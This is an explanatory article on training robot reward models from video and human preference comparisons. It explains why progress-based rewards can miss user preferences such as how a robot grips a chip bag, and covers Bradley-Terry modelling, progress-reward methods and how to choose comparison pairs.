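# Learning robot reward models from video that reflect user preferences beyond task progress

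## Rewards learned from video and what users care about

A visual reward model is a learned function that gives numerical scores to images or video of a robot. Engineers use the scores to train the robot or to choose among several possible next actions, so its behaviour comes to favour whatever scores well. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm that learned to pick up a bag of chips by imitating a varied group of human operators. Once deployed, the arm often squeezed the bag in the middle, which lifts it but may crush the chips. The user wanted the chips intact and would have preferred the arm to hold the packaging by its edges. A score that checks only whether the bag has left the table rates both grips the same.

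### The working vocabulary

A policy is the program that chooses a robot's actions from what it observes. The chip-bag policy takes images from a camera on the arm's wrist and an external camera, and outputs a probability distribution over the arm's next motions. A rollout is one recorded attempt at the task, here mostly seen as video.

A reward is a number attached to one moment of a rollout. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, gives the example of a robot reaching for an object on a desk, which might earn a positive reward for getting close and a negative one for hitting an obstacle. The return is the total over the whole rollout. Suppose a reward model gives three moments of the edge grip 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, and three matching moments of the squeeze 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The returns are 2 and 1. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, attempt after attempt, so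 that its expected return goes up. (Many formulations also shrink later rewards by a discount factor; the plain sum is enough here.)

*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) defines the reward model for camera-based robots as a map from a sequence of observations and a written instruction to one reward per time step. The definition does not specify what the reward measures, so it can include progress, quality of execution and safety.

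A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels holds 49,152 numbers, most of them irrelevant to the task. Visual reward models therefore usually start with an image encoder, a network that turns an image into a much shorter list of numbers called an embedding. Tian and colleagues use embeddings of 32 numbers in their simulated experiments. According to *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026), most approaches then score an image by the distance between its embedding and that of a goal image. Those that learn from video demonstrations mostly train the encoder so that this distance estimates the number of frames between the image and the goal.

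The reward can't reflect information that the encoder discards. If a squeezed bag and a bag held by its edge have the same embedding, they get the same score, however the reward is calculated. RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning), the method behind the chip-bag experiments, therefore uses people's feedback to train the encoder, then rewards similarity to a video the user likes.

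### Completion, progress and preference

Task completion is binary, such as whether or not a robot has lifted a bag off the table. Task progress is a matter of degree, and a reward based on it rises as the scene gets closer to completion, however the robot does the task. User preference covers how a person wants the task done as well as whether it gets done.

A rollout can do well on the first two and badly on the third. Tian and colleagues recorded a robot instructed to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot reaches the lid, lifts it and moves it toward the table, but the lid hits the bowl on the way. The collision hardly affects task progress. Here the instruction stated the constraint, but users often leave constraints out. For example, they may not think to say that the chips shouldn't be crushed until they hear it happen.

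Preferences come in many kinds. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical user who wants a robot clearing a kitchen counter to stack plates by colour, move cups one at a time but push food scraps in large groups, and stay well away from the expensive espresso machine. The paper's later hardware experiments add preferences about grip and care. The robot should lift a cup by its handle, because fingers inside it would contaminate the water, and lay a fork gently in a bowl rather than drop it. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) adds hygiene (serving toast with the spatula without touching it with the gripper's fingers), speed, and formality (a small plate to the left of the main one makes a more formal table than a small plate to the right). In one of its simulated tasks, the robot must put the bread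 in its box before it puts the can in another. The last frame of the video looks the same in either order, so a reward for order must use more of the rollout than its end.

Those examples come from researchers, whereas *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) studied people who mostly knew little about robotics. Twelve participants aged 19 to 28 compared 36 pairs of videos of a simulated arm moving a can from a table to a bin, then explained in interviews what they had looked at. All of them prioritised either safety (collisions, distances and contact force) or efficiency (speed, path length, time and power use). Fewer recognised the quality of the movement as a separate criterion, though many mentioned aspects of it when explaining their choices, such as smoothness, the approach to the grasp or the angle of the can. Some said they would ignore the specialised measures that roboticists use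 for arms. The sample and single task are too narrow to establish what users in general want, but the answers already varied widely.

Two of the criteria, contact force and power use, are not visible in video, though participants said they would weigh them if given the figures. The chip bag poses a milder version of this problem, since video shows where the gripper closes but not how hard it squeezes or what state the chips inside are in. A user judging from video therefore has to rely on where the gripper closes, and so does a reward model trained on that user's judgments.

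In this literature, a preference between two videos is not always a user preference in the sense used here. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) uses a teacher model to label which of two videos of the same task shows more progress, and allows a tie only when both reach the same level of completion. Under that rule, the two ways of lifting the chips would tie. *Robometer* (2026) generates preference labels from existing and synthetic recordings, with no additional human preference labels, to support a model that predicts progress. *CLIFT* (2026) uses human comparisons to calibrate a broader reward, meant to cover progress, execution quality and safety together, as the criteria by which a human operator accepts or rejects a rollout.

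### Why people compare videos

It can be hard to write a formula that tells a robot what to value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The formula would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to express "clean" or "scrambled" in those terms. An engineer can write a simpler formula, but training on it often produces behaviour that scores well without satisfying the person.

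Demonstrations avoid the formula but have their own problems. Bıyık points out that robot arms with many joints are hard to control by hand, and that people's habits distort their demonstrations even when control is easy. In one driving study the thesis cites, people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they did.

People could also score each video, but it is hard to make a score mean the same thing on the fiftieth clip as on the first. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses such scores and lets participants choose their own number of rating categories, two or more. Participants could also go below their own scale later, to −1 for instance, which suggests it is hard to fix a scale before seeing the range of behaviour. A comparison needs no scale because the person only says which of two videos is better, overall or on a named criterion. Christiano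 and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give than absolute scores in some domains, and equally useful for learning what they wanted. Comparisons can also capture things that no one thought to measure, which is why *RobotArena ∞* (2025) adds them to its automated scores. Its evaluators see two videos that start from identical conditions, without knowing which policy produced which, and say which did better.

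The drawback of comparisons is that each answer carries little information. A choice between two videos yields at most one bit, by Bıyık's accounting, while a label from five ordered categories could yield up to log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits. So ratings are better in theory if people can give them consistently, and otherwise comparisons are better. With either method, people can't judge everything the robot does, because reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They judge a sample, and a learned reward model scores the rest.

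### From choices to numbers

To learn a reward from comparisons, one needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one item. For rollouts A and B with returns R(A) and R(B):

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

The edge grip has a return of 2 and the squeeze has a return of 1, so the model's predicted probability that the user will choose the edge grip is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) ≈ 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Equal returns give a probability of 0.50, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points is used to estimate who will win.

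In practice, only people's answers are known, so training adjusts the reward model to make those answers as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between returns, so returns of 12 and 11 would fit exactly as well as 2 and 1. Comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the reward, and a learned return of 2 can be interpreted only relative to another rollout's return.

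The formula also assumes that people often make mistakes when two videos are close in value and almost never when they are far apart. Bıyık makes the amount of error adjustable by multiplying every return by a "rationality coefficient". A coefficient of zero makes the choice random, while a coefficient of 3 raises the probability of choosing a video with a return of 2 over one with a return of 1 from 0.73 to 0.95. Christiano and colleagues add a different correction, because a tired or distracted person can press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. They assume that 10% of responses are random, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps the probability at 0.95 however large the gap in returns.

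A stronger assumption is that one number per rollout can represent everything the person cares about. Torne and colleagues describe a pair of rollouts in which one robot picks up the toast with its gripper fingers and the other uses the spatula but drops the toast. The formula can use a person's answer about which is better, but it is far from clear what that answer means.

### What counts as the true reward

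The ground-truth reward is the reward that states what the user wants. In simulation researchers know it exactly, because they wrote it. One task from Tian and colleagues has a small robot push an object to a goal region while keeping away from an off-limits zone, and the true reward at each moment is:

r = −(distance from object to goal) − 2 × (1 if the object is closer to the zone than a set safety distance, otherwise 0)

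The first term is progress and the second is preference. The simulator supplies exact positions, so the researchers can compute r for every frame and have a "simulated human" rank videos by it. This makes the experiments clean, but the preference doesn't come from a real user. The researchers chose the value of 2 for how much the simulated user dislikes the zone.

On a real robot no such formula exists, so human judgments take its place. Tian and colleagues use evaluations from RoboArena, a benchmark of real robot trials in which a person scores each rollout from 0 to 100. In the chip-bag experiments, the user graded each behaviour as good or bad. Those experiments also include a comparison policy labelled "GT" (ground truth), based on 100 rankings the researchers made by hand. Such judgments cover whole rollouts, not single frames, and people make mistakes, so a reward model's disagreement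 with a person is weaker evidence against the model than disagreement with a formula in simulation.

When a true reward is available for every frame, researchers often compare it with the learned one using Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. In the five invented frames below from the pushing task, the object moves steadily towards the goal but gets too close to the off-limits zone in frame 3. The last column ranks the frames by a pure progress reward. In both rankings, rank 1 is the lowest score.

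| Frame | Distance to goal | Too close to zone | True reward | Rank by true reward | Rank by progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | no | −1.0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | no | −0.8 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | yes | −2.6 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | no | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | no | −0.2 | 5 | 5 |

With no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6S / [n(n² − 1)], where n is the number of items and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. The differences are 1, 1, −2, 0 and 0, so S is 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. This is fairly high, even though the reward missed the one thing the user objected to. Raising the penalty from 2 to 200 would leave the correlation at 0.7, because the order of the frames would stay the same. If the object is too close in frame 4 as well, the correlation drops to 0.2.

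The result also depends on which two lists are correlated. Tian and colleagues correlate learned rewards with the true reward and average over 100 videos. A common alternative, value-order correlation, compares a model's scores with the order of the frames in expert videos. This tests whether the model tracks progress, so the progress reward in the table would score a perfect 1.

### A short history

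Early methods computed rewards from hand-coded features, such as the distance from gripper to object, and inferred the weights from demonstrations. By 2012 several groups were learning from people's rankings, still with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues replaced the features with deep networks in 2017, and successors such as T-REX and PEBBLE also trained one reward model per task. Pretrained image encoders then made it practical to score camera images by their distance from a goal, and in 2023 Tian and colleagues began to tune such encoders with preference comparisons. Embedding distances tend to become less reliable when the viewpoint, lighting or robot changes, as *Yuheng* (2026) notes. Recent work instead uses vision-language models, which are general models that take images and text and answer in text, and trains them further on large collections of robot video. *Yuheng*,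 from November 2026, takes this approach and estimates progress by matching a rollout against reference images of the task.

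## When a progress reward is enough and when it misleads

Most progress rewards are based on the assumption that, in a recording of a task done properly, later frames are closer to completion than earlier ones. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) find this assumption behind many of the methods they survey in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. It makes labels easy to get, because the frames of every video are already in order, but the labels reflect only that order. The label for frame 60 of a chip-bag video doesn't show whether the gripper has the bag by its edge or by its middle.

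### Distance to a goal image

A reward based on the distance to a goal image needs an encoder whose embeddings change as the task advances. *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues, 2019) introduces temporal cycle consistency (TCC), a method that trains such an encoder using only a set of videos of the same action.

Suppose one video shows a person pouring from a teapot and another shows a person pouring from a wine bottle. The training procedure picks a frame from the first video, say frame 25, where the hand touches the teapot. It finds the frame in the second video with the closest embedding, then finds the closest match to that frame back in the first video. With a good encoder, this leads back to frame 25. If it leads to frame 40, the procedure adjusts the encoder.

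Picking a single nearest frame would give the procedure no gradient to follow, so TCC uses a weighted average instead. For the embedding u of frame i and the second video's embeddings v₁, v₂ and so on:

ṽ = Σ αⱼvⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(−‖u − vⱼ‖²) / Σₖ exp(−‖u − vₖ‖²)

Applying the same weighting to the distances between ṽ and the frames of the first video gives each frame k a probability βₖ. The expected end of the round trip is μ = Σ kβₖ, and the simplest loss is (μ − i)². Starting at frame 25 and ending at frame 40 therefore gives a loss of 225. Dwibedi and colleagues also include the spread of the β values in the loss, to favour a sharp match.

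Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, turned the encoder into a reward. They average the embeddings of the last frames of all the demonstrations to get a goal embedding g, then score an image s as

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where φ(s) is the image's embedding and κ is a constant that keeps the numbers in a convenient range for training. Nobody has to label a frame or match up two videos by hand. The demonstrations came from agents with different bodies, and the reward also worked for bodies that were absent from the encoder's training videos.

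That transfer depends on ignoring how each agent does the task. In Zakka and colleagues' example of putting five pens in a cup, a human hand would probably scoop up all five, while a two-fingered gripper might have to move them one at a time. XIRL is designed to measure both strategies on one scale of progress. But on the same simulated benchmark, Tian and colleagues set up a task whose user wants objects pushed to the goal together instead of one by one. This user cares about the very difference that XIRL is designed to ignore. When they trained a TCC reward on 500 demonstrations, it gave high scores even to videos the user disliked, as long as the objects moved towards the goal.

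### Elapsed time and rewound videos

Another approach trains a network to output progress directly. The usual target for frame t of a demonstration with T frames is t/T, so frame 30 of 120 gets 0.25. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses this target with about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own setting, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data. The network receives the frames so far and a written instruction, and training minimises the squared difference between its output and t/T.

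Two precautions stop the network from taking shortcuts. If the instruction belongs to a different video, the target is 0 for every frame, which discourages the network from rewarding motion regardless of the instruction. The network also gets a position marker only for the first image, because with a marker on every frame it could predict progress from the frame number.

Demonstrations show only success, so a network trained on them may give high scores to failures it has never encountered. ReWiND manufactures failures by playing part of a video backwards. If the video of a robot picking up a cup reverses just after the grasp, it looks as though the robot has dropped the cup. For a ten-frame demonstration that reverses at frame 6 and goes back three frames, the targets are:

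0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3

So the network learns to lower its score when a robot undoes its work. Some rewound videos are physically impossible, but Zhang and colleagues argue that these do no harm because a real robot will never produce them.

The more serious limitation is that every frame of a rewound video comes from a successful demonstration. Crushed chips appear only if a demonstrator crushed them and still lifted the bag, and then the crushing counts as progress. Tian and colleagues object that altered successes don't reproduce the failures that dominate when robots act on their own. In one of their videos, a robot pouring nuts from a cup towards a plate spills some outside it, yet ReWiND's score keeps rising.

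Elapsed time as a fraction of a recording's length (t/T) is an unreliable measure even of progress. If a demonstrator hesitates for the middle third of a recording, the labels still rise from 0.33 to 0.67 though nothing has happened. *Yuheng* criticises t/T for this reason, and because models trained on it predict rising progress when a robot has stalled. It also notes that an instruction doesn't specify how much progress each step represents. Touching a drawer could be 20% of closing it by one standard and 60% by another. In Yuheng, an operator therefore picks key frames from one demonstration and assigns each a percentage, and the model places new images on that scale. Its training labels come from written rubrics applied to 16,321 recordings, including failures. Training the same network on these labels instead of t/T roughly halved the error per frame.

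*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single progress score with a separate reward function for each step of a task. One VLM splits the task into steps and writes the reward functions, and another checks images to decide when a step is complete. Policies trained from scratch with these rewards on 75 simulated tasks reached an average success rate of 49%, compared with 4% to 12% for policies trained with five visual progress models. The comparison isn't quite fair, because RoboStep's rewards use object positions and other quantities taken directly from the simulator, while the visual models have to infer them from images. Still, it suggests that a score meant for whole tasks can be a poor guide for a policy that starts with no skill.

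Neither repair targets the user's preferences. Yuheng's percentages must rise from 0 to 1 along the reference demonstration, so they still measure progress, though on a better scale. RoboStep can include safety terms as well as conditions such as keeping a firm grasp, but these come from a VLM's description of the task, without input from the user.

### Shuffled frames and final grades

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) presents Generative Value Learning (GVL), which requires no reward training. GVL gives a general VLM 30 frames from a video and a description of the task, and prompts it for a completion percentage for each frame. When the frames were in order, the VLM tended to return steadily rising percentages regardless of the quality of the attempt. Ma and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from training on ordered video.

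GVL therefore shuffles the frames so that the VLM has to score each one by its content. It still tells the VLM which frame came first, because many videos are just as plausible backwards. For example, a reversed video of a robot opening a drawer shows a robot closing one. The VLM also generates each percentage with its earlier answers in context, which helps keep the scores consistent. Putting the scores back in video order gives a progress curve without any robot-specific training.

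Shuffling the frames removes a shortcut but doesn't change the definition of progress. For an expert's video, the correct value is still t/T. The scores follow the order of the frames less closely in clumsy attempts, partly because a robot that tries again produces images resembling earlier ones. This makes GVL useful for finding fumbled recordings. But a robot that squeezes the chip bag in one smooth motion doesn't fumble, so there is no reason to expect a low score.

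Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, train VLMs to give a whole attempt one grade, from 1 to 5:

| Grade | What the final state shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change towards the goal |
| 3 | Good progress, but with a major requirement or several requirements violated |
| 4 | The right region and intent, with one minor requirement missed |
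| 5 | All requirements satisfied |

Their main source, Open X-Embodiment, contains only successes, which all get a 5. To get lower grades without filming failures, they keep the video and change the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success at "place pepper in the shelf" and no success at "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short. A VLM then checks the proposed grades and rejects doubtful ones. They add natural successes and failures from RoboArena, converting its human scores to the same scale, for a total of 45,072 training examples.

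The rubric grades the final state, so the route, the grip and the order of the steps count only if they affect that state or the instruction mentions them. A demonstrator who squeezed the bag gets the same 5 as one who held its edge. RoboArena is a partial exception, since its human evaluators watched the whole attempt and some may have lowered their scores because of how the robot did the task. But they were scoring how well the robot carried out the instruction, and they weren't its eventual users.

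### Two routes past an off-limits zone

In the pushing task from the RAPL experiments, the true reward subtracts 2 for every frame in or too near the off-limits zone, so it is easy to calculate how much reward is lost by leaving out a preference. In an invented example based on this task, the robot can push the object straight through the zone or take a detour that needs one more frame.

| | Straight path | Detour |
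|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal, frame by frame | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Frames in the zone | 2 | 0 |
| Return from distance alone | −6 | −9 |
| Penalty for the zone | −4 | 0 |
| True return | −10 | −9 |
| Grade for the final state | 5 | 5 |

The user prefers the detour by one point, but the distance reward scores the straight path three points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a true gap of one point means that the user picks the detour about 73% of the time. The distance reward wrongly predicts that the user will pick the straight path about 95% of the time. Training a policy on this reward would make matters worse, because more effective training would make the object cross the zone more reliably. A final grade avoids this mistake but gives both routes the same score.

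Changing the scale doesn't help either. If progress runs from 0 to 1, each frame scores 1 − distance/3. The straight path then totals 0 + 1/3 + 2/3 + 1 = 2, and the detour totals 0 + 0 + 1/3 + 2/3 + 1, also 2. They tie only because the detour has an extra frame that adds to its total. If the object stays at the goal for one more frame on the straight path, so that both videos have five, the straight path totals 3 and again scores higher. The true returns are still −10 and −9, since a frame at the goal adds no penalty.

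Whether the distance reward misleads also depends on how much the user dislikes the zone. With a penalty of w per frame, the straight path returns −6 − 2w, so the detour is better only when w is above 1.5. A user with a mild dislike of the zone, say w = 1, would still choose the straight path, as the distance reward does. A progress reward can omit a preference without harm if the preference is too weak to change which behaviour the user wants.

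### Comparing for completion and comparing for preference

Training on comparisons can teach a reward model to prefer the detour, but only if the person comparing the two routes applies that preference when choosing. *Robometer* describes a model that learns from a huge number of comparisons, but these are based on which video better completes the task.

Robometer starts from a VLM with about four billion parameters. Its input is an instruction with one or two videos, and in training each video is cut to eight frames so that length doesn't give away the answer. Two losses do most of the work:

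- The progress loss applies to each frame of the first video. The model spreads its prediction over ten bins between 0 and 1, and training pushes the prediction towards the target, which is t/T for an expert demonstration.
- The preference loss applies to the pair. If the model gives probability p to the first video being better, the loss is −log p when the label agrees and −log(1 − p) when it doesn't. A p of 0.8 costs 0.22 if it is right and 1.61 if it is wrong.

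A third loss trains the model to detect when the task is complete. To compute a robot's reward, Robometer takes a single video as input and uses the progress output. The comparisons affect this output only indirectly, through the parts of the network that the outputs share.

The data, called RBM-1M, contain more than a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. Many are failures, which earlier progress models could hardly use because nobody knows what percentage to write beside each frame of a failed attempt. A comparison needs no percentage. The training procedure builds its pairs in three ways:

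- It sets two attempts at the same task against each other when they differ in outcome or recorded progress, and labels the more successful one as better.
- It takes videos of two different tasks, picks one of the instructions, and labels the matching video as better.
- It sets part of an expert video against a version that runs backwards, and labels the forward version as better.

None of these recipes compares two complete successes at the same task. Both routes past the zone end with the object at the goal, and both ways of lifting the chips succeed, so the recipes produce no label comparing them. Applying the same recipes to another million recordings wouldn't fill this gap. The first recipe treats human scores from RoboArena as recorded progress, so an evaluator's taste may influence some labels, but only by accident.

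The comparisons work well for their intended purpose. *Robometer* tests how well final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts, using Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. On scenes from outside the training data, a model trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons without failed recordings raised this to 0.54, and including the failures raised it to 0.64. The correlation with frame order in successful videos was almost the same for all three models (0.93, 0.95 and 0.94), so a model can follow successful videos almost perfectly and still rank attempts poorly.

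*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods by what their outputs indicate, such as how far along the robot is or which of two attempts is better. It defines "better" relative to a fixed task or criterion, which for Robometer is completion. A reward model for the zone task would need pairs of successful routes, labelled by someone who cares about the zone.

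### What progress rewards do well

Preference labels from people are slow to collect. In their hardware experiments, Tian and colleagues needed about a day to collect 200 preference rankings for a single task. Progress labels take almost no effort once a recording exists, and hundreds of thousands of recordings already exist.

A progress reward also gives a robot something to learn from before it first succeeds. In simulation, Lee and colleagues trained VLMs to predict either success or progress for whole attempts, then used the predictions as rewards to train policies. Policies trained on progress scores, whether continuous or in five grades, did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's own reward. Policies trained on predicted success did much worse. Even a single progress score at the end of an attempt helps, because it separates a near miss from an attempt that achieved nothing.

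The same model can also serve many tasks. ReWiND needs only a written description to start on a new task, although in its experiments a person still confirmed each success. With a RoboReward model that had not been trained on either task, a real robot arm went from 5% to 50% success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With rewards from a human, it reached 75% and 90%. Robometer raised a pretrained policy's success rate on one task from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes, and the policy learned to avoid some collisions and to stop moving the wrong object.

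The last result shows that users often prefer the same behavior that makes progress on the task. A robot that bumps into things also tends to fail, so training for success removes some of the bumping. And when a robot opens a drawer only one time in ten, its user probably cares more about whether it succeeds than about how it moves. However, these experiments measured success rates, so they can't show whether users would like the successful attempts.

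### Checking whether progress will do

The main question is whether the user cares about differences between successful rollouts. To find out, an engineer can record a few dozen successes and show them to the user in pairs. The recordings should come from the robot that will do the job, because the demonstrators may all have avoided undesirable behaviour that the robot shows. If the user has no consistent preference, a progress reward is probably enough. This may well be the case for opening a drawer, but clearly not for handling the chip bag.

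A reward for completion can cover a user's preference if the preference shows in the last frame. For example, a user who wants the small plate to the left of the main one can specify that in a goal image or in the instruction. The last frame usually doesn't show the robot's route, its grip or the order of its steps.

It also helps to ask whether the unwanted behaviour sets the task back. When a robot drops a marker on the way to a pen holder, Robometer's progress estimate falls sharply. But spilling nuts or knocking a bowl with a lid doesn't stop the task from advancing. The engineer can run the reward model on a few clips with a known bad moment and see whether the score drops there. A constraint written into the instruction needs the same check, because all three models that Tian and colleagues tested gave high rewards when the lid hit the bowl, even though the instruction had ruled this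 out. Those models' agreement with human judges was also lowest on the most complex tasks.

A distance reward penalizes the detour around the zone because it takes longer, even though the user prefers it. If the edge grip takes exactly as long as the squeeze, a progress reward scores them equally, and the policy will probably keep whichever grip it started with. That may be acceptable if that grip is already a good one.

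How accurate a progress reward must be depends on its use. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 real-robot videos and found that the best final scores rank whole attempts well enough to select and filter recordings. Frame-by-frame scores followed the course of an attempt more closely than the actual state of the task. Filtering finished videos only requires ranking them correctly, but reinforcement learning repeatedly favours high-scoring behaviour, including behaviour that the reward model overrates. A progress reward that is good enough to discard failed recordings may therefore be unsafe to use for training.

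The first of these checks needs few answers. A user who picks the edge grip in 18 out of 20 pairs clearly cares how the robot holds the bag. At 200 rankings a day, ranking 20 pairs would take a tenth of a day.

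## Collecting comparisons of robot videos

A user's comparisons of twenty pairs of videos can reveal that they care how a robot holds a chip bag, but training a reward model usually takes more comparisons. The model can learn a distinction only if the videos show it, so collection starts with choosing the rollouts.

### What the videos must contain

Suppose that in every successful video the robot holds the bag by its edge, and in every failure it squeezes the bag and drops it. A user who wants intact chips will prefer the successes, but so will a user who only wants the bag off the table. A reward for lifting the bag fits both users' answers perfectly, and more comparisons of the same kind won't separate them. Other pairs do:

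| Pair | User who wants intact chips | User who only wants the bag lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Edge grip, lifted, against squeeze, dropped | Edge grip | Edge grip |
| Edge grip, lifted, against squeeze, lifted | Edge grip | No preference |
| Edge grip, dropped, against squeeze, lifted | Depends on how much the chips matter | Squeeze |

The middle row separates success from care. The last row shows how the user weighs one against the other. Without such pairs, a model could learn to rank a careful failure above a rough success.

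For their hardware experiments, Tian and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations per task, deliberately covering several ways of doing each task. They trained a policy on these demonstrations and recorded its rollouts from varied starting positions, so the videos showed mistakes that this robot actually makes. They then asked the user to rank the videos.

The mix of good and bad grasps in the recordings also affects how many comparisons are about the grip. In tests, the user approved of about 40% of the initial policy's chip-bag grasps and 20% of its cup grasps. If the recordings had the same mix, a random pair of videos would show one good and one bad grasp 48% of the time for bags (2 × 0.4 × 0.6) and 32% of the time for cups. If a policy used the preferred grip only once in 20 attempts, the figure would fall below 10%, and most answers would be about something other than the grip. An engineer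 would then do better to demonstrate the preferred grip.

In simulation, Tian and colleagues chose videos whose true rewards were spread roughly evenly from low to high. This is sensible, but it requires knowing the true reward. With a real user, the engineer has to guess what might matter to them and vary that across the videos.

A set of recordings can also lack the behaviour the user wants. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), ten people corrected a robot with written remarks, and the robot picked each new attempt from 32 recordings. The number of rounds people needed clustered around two values, and the researchers suspect that the recordings didn't include what some participants wanted.

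### Short segments or whole rollouts

Both videos in a pair should start from the same conditions. Otherwise, the user may prefer one only because it had an easier start. For this reason, *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a system for ranking robot policies from videos, pairs videos that have the same task and initial arrangement of objects.

The next choice is how much of each rollout to show. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed-length segments because people struggle to compare long rollouts reliably. Segments also make it clearer which part of a video a user's preference refers to. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the total reward of each video, so if a user prefers one 60-frame rollout to another, the extra reward can be assigned to the grasp, the lift or an irrelevant change in the background. Showing only ten frames around the grasp leaves fewer possibilities,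 but *PAWS* notes that many ways of dividing reward among a segment's frames still give the same total.

But a segment can leave out what the user cares about. Ten frames won't show whether the robot put the bread in its box before putting the can in the other, or whether a loosely held fork later fell. If two segments come from different stages of a task, the user may also pick the later one simply because it is closer to completion. Whole rollouts therefore suit preferences about order, route or total time, while segments suit preferences about a particular moment, such as how the robot grips an object.

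### Pairs, rankings and ties

Ranking three videos gives up to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, of information because there are six possible orders, and it settles three pairs at once. Comparing two videos gives at most one bit, and ranking four gives up to 4.6 bits. Per video watched, the limits are 0.5 bits for a pair, 0.9 for three videos and 1.1 for four, which favours longer rankings as long as the user can keep all the videos in mind. Bıyık also considers asking only for the best of several videos. Choosing the best of four gives at most 2 bits, but the user doesn't have to order the rest.

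RAPL trains its encoder on triplets of videos. If the user ranks video A above B and B above C, RAPL treats B as more similar to A than C is, in the respects that matter to the user. Direct reward prediction can use the same ranking as three pairwise comparisons.

Ties are common when both videos show the robot succeeding. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) had ten people compare videos of successful robots from two sources on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 meant no preference. Participants preferred one source in 69.7% of all comparisons and in 80.4% of those without a tie. If the 69.7% counts ties as non-wins, about 13% of the answers were ties.

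A tie is useful evidence that the user doesn't care about the differences between the two videos. If ties aren't allowed, the user has to choose at random, and the model then learns a weak preference from that choice. But people can also use ties to avoid hard judgments. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which studied aesthetic judgments rather than robots, annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7% of pairs, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. Disagreeing with a consensus isn't a problem when the reward is for a single user, so the case for allowing ties is stronger there. In training, a tie can count as a preference probability of 0.5.

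### Choosing the next pair

Active query selection uses the answers so far to choose the next pair to compare, so that users aren't asked questions whose answers the reward model can already predict. *APReL* (2021), which presents a software library for such methods, describes a 2017 method by Sadigh and colleagues. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Their method considers many candidate sets of weights, and each answer makes some of them less probable. It picks the pair that should remove the most probability, or "volume", from the candidates, whichever answer the user gives.

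Later methods maximise information gain instead:

information gain = H(predicted answer) − average of H(answer according to each candidate)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certain answer. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) explains that the first term favours pairs whose outcome the model can't predict, while the second penalises pairs the user would find hard to answer. The best pair is one where the candidates make confident but conflicting predictions.

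For the two routes past the off-limits zone, suppose there are two equally likely candidates: a user who doesn't mind the zone, and one who deducts 2 points for each frame in it. "Volume removed" is the smaller of the amounts that the two possible answers would remove.

| Pair | Chance of choosing the detour, no penalty | Chance with a penalty of 2 | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
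| Detour against straight path | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.41 bits |
| Detour against an object that never moves | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 bits |
| Detour against an identical detour | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

Volume removal picks the two identical videos, although comparing them provides no information, while information gain picks the detour and the straight path. *APReL* notes that later researchers found that volume removal is ill-posed and identified cases where it fails. In simulations for *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), adding an "About Equal" answer greatly improved volume removal, but learning was still faster with information gain.

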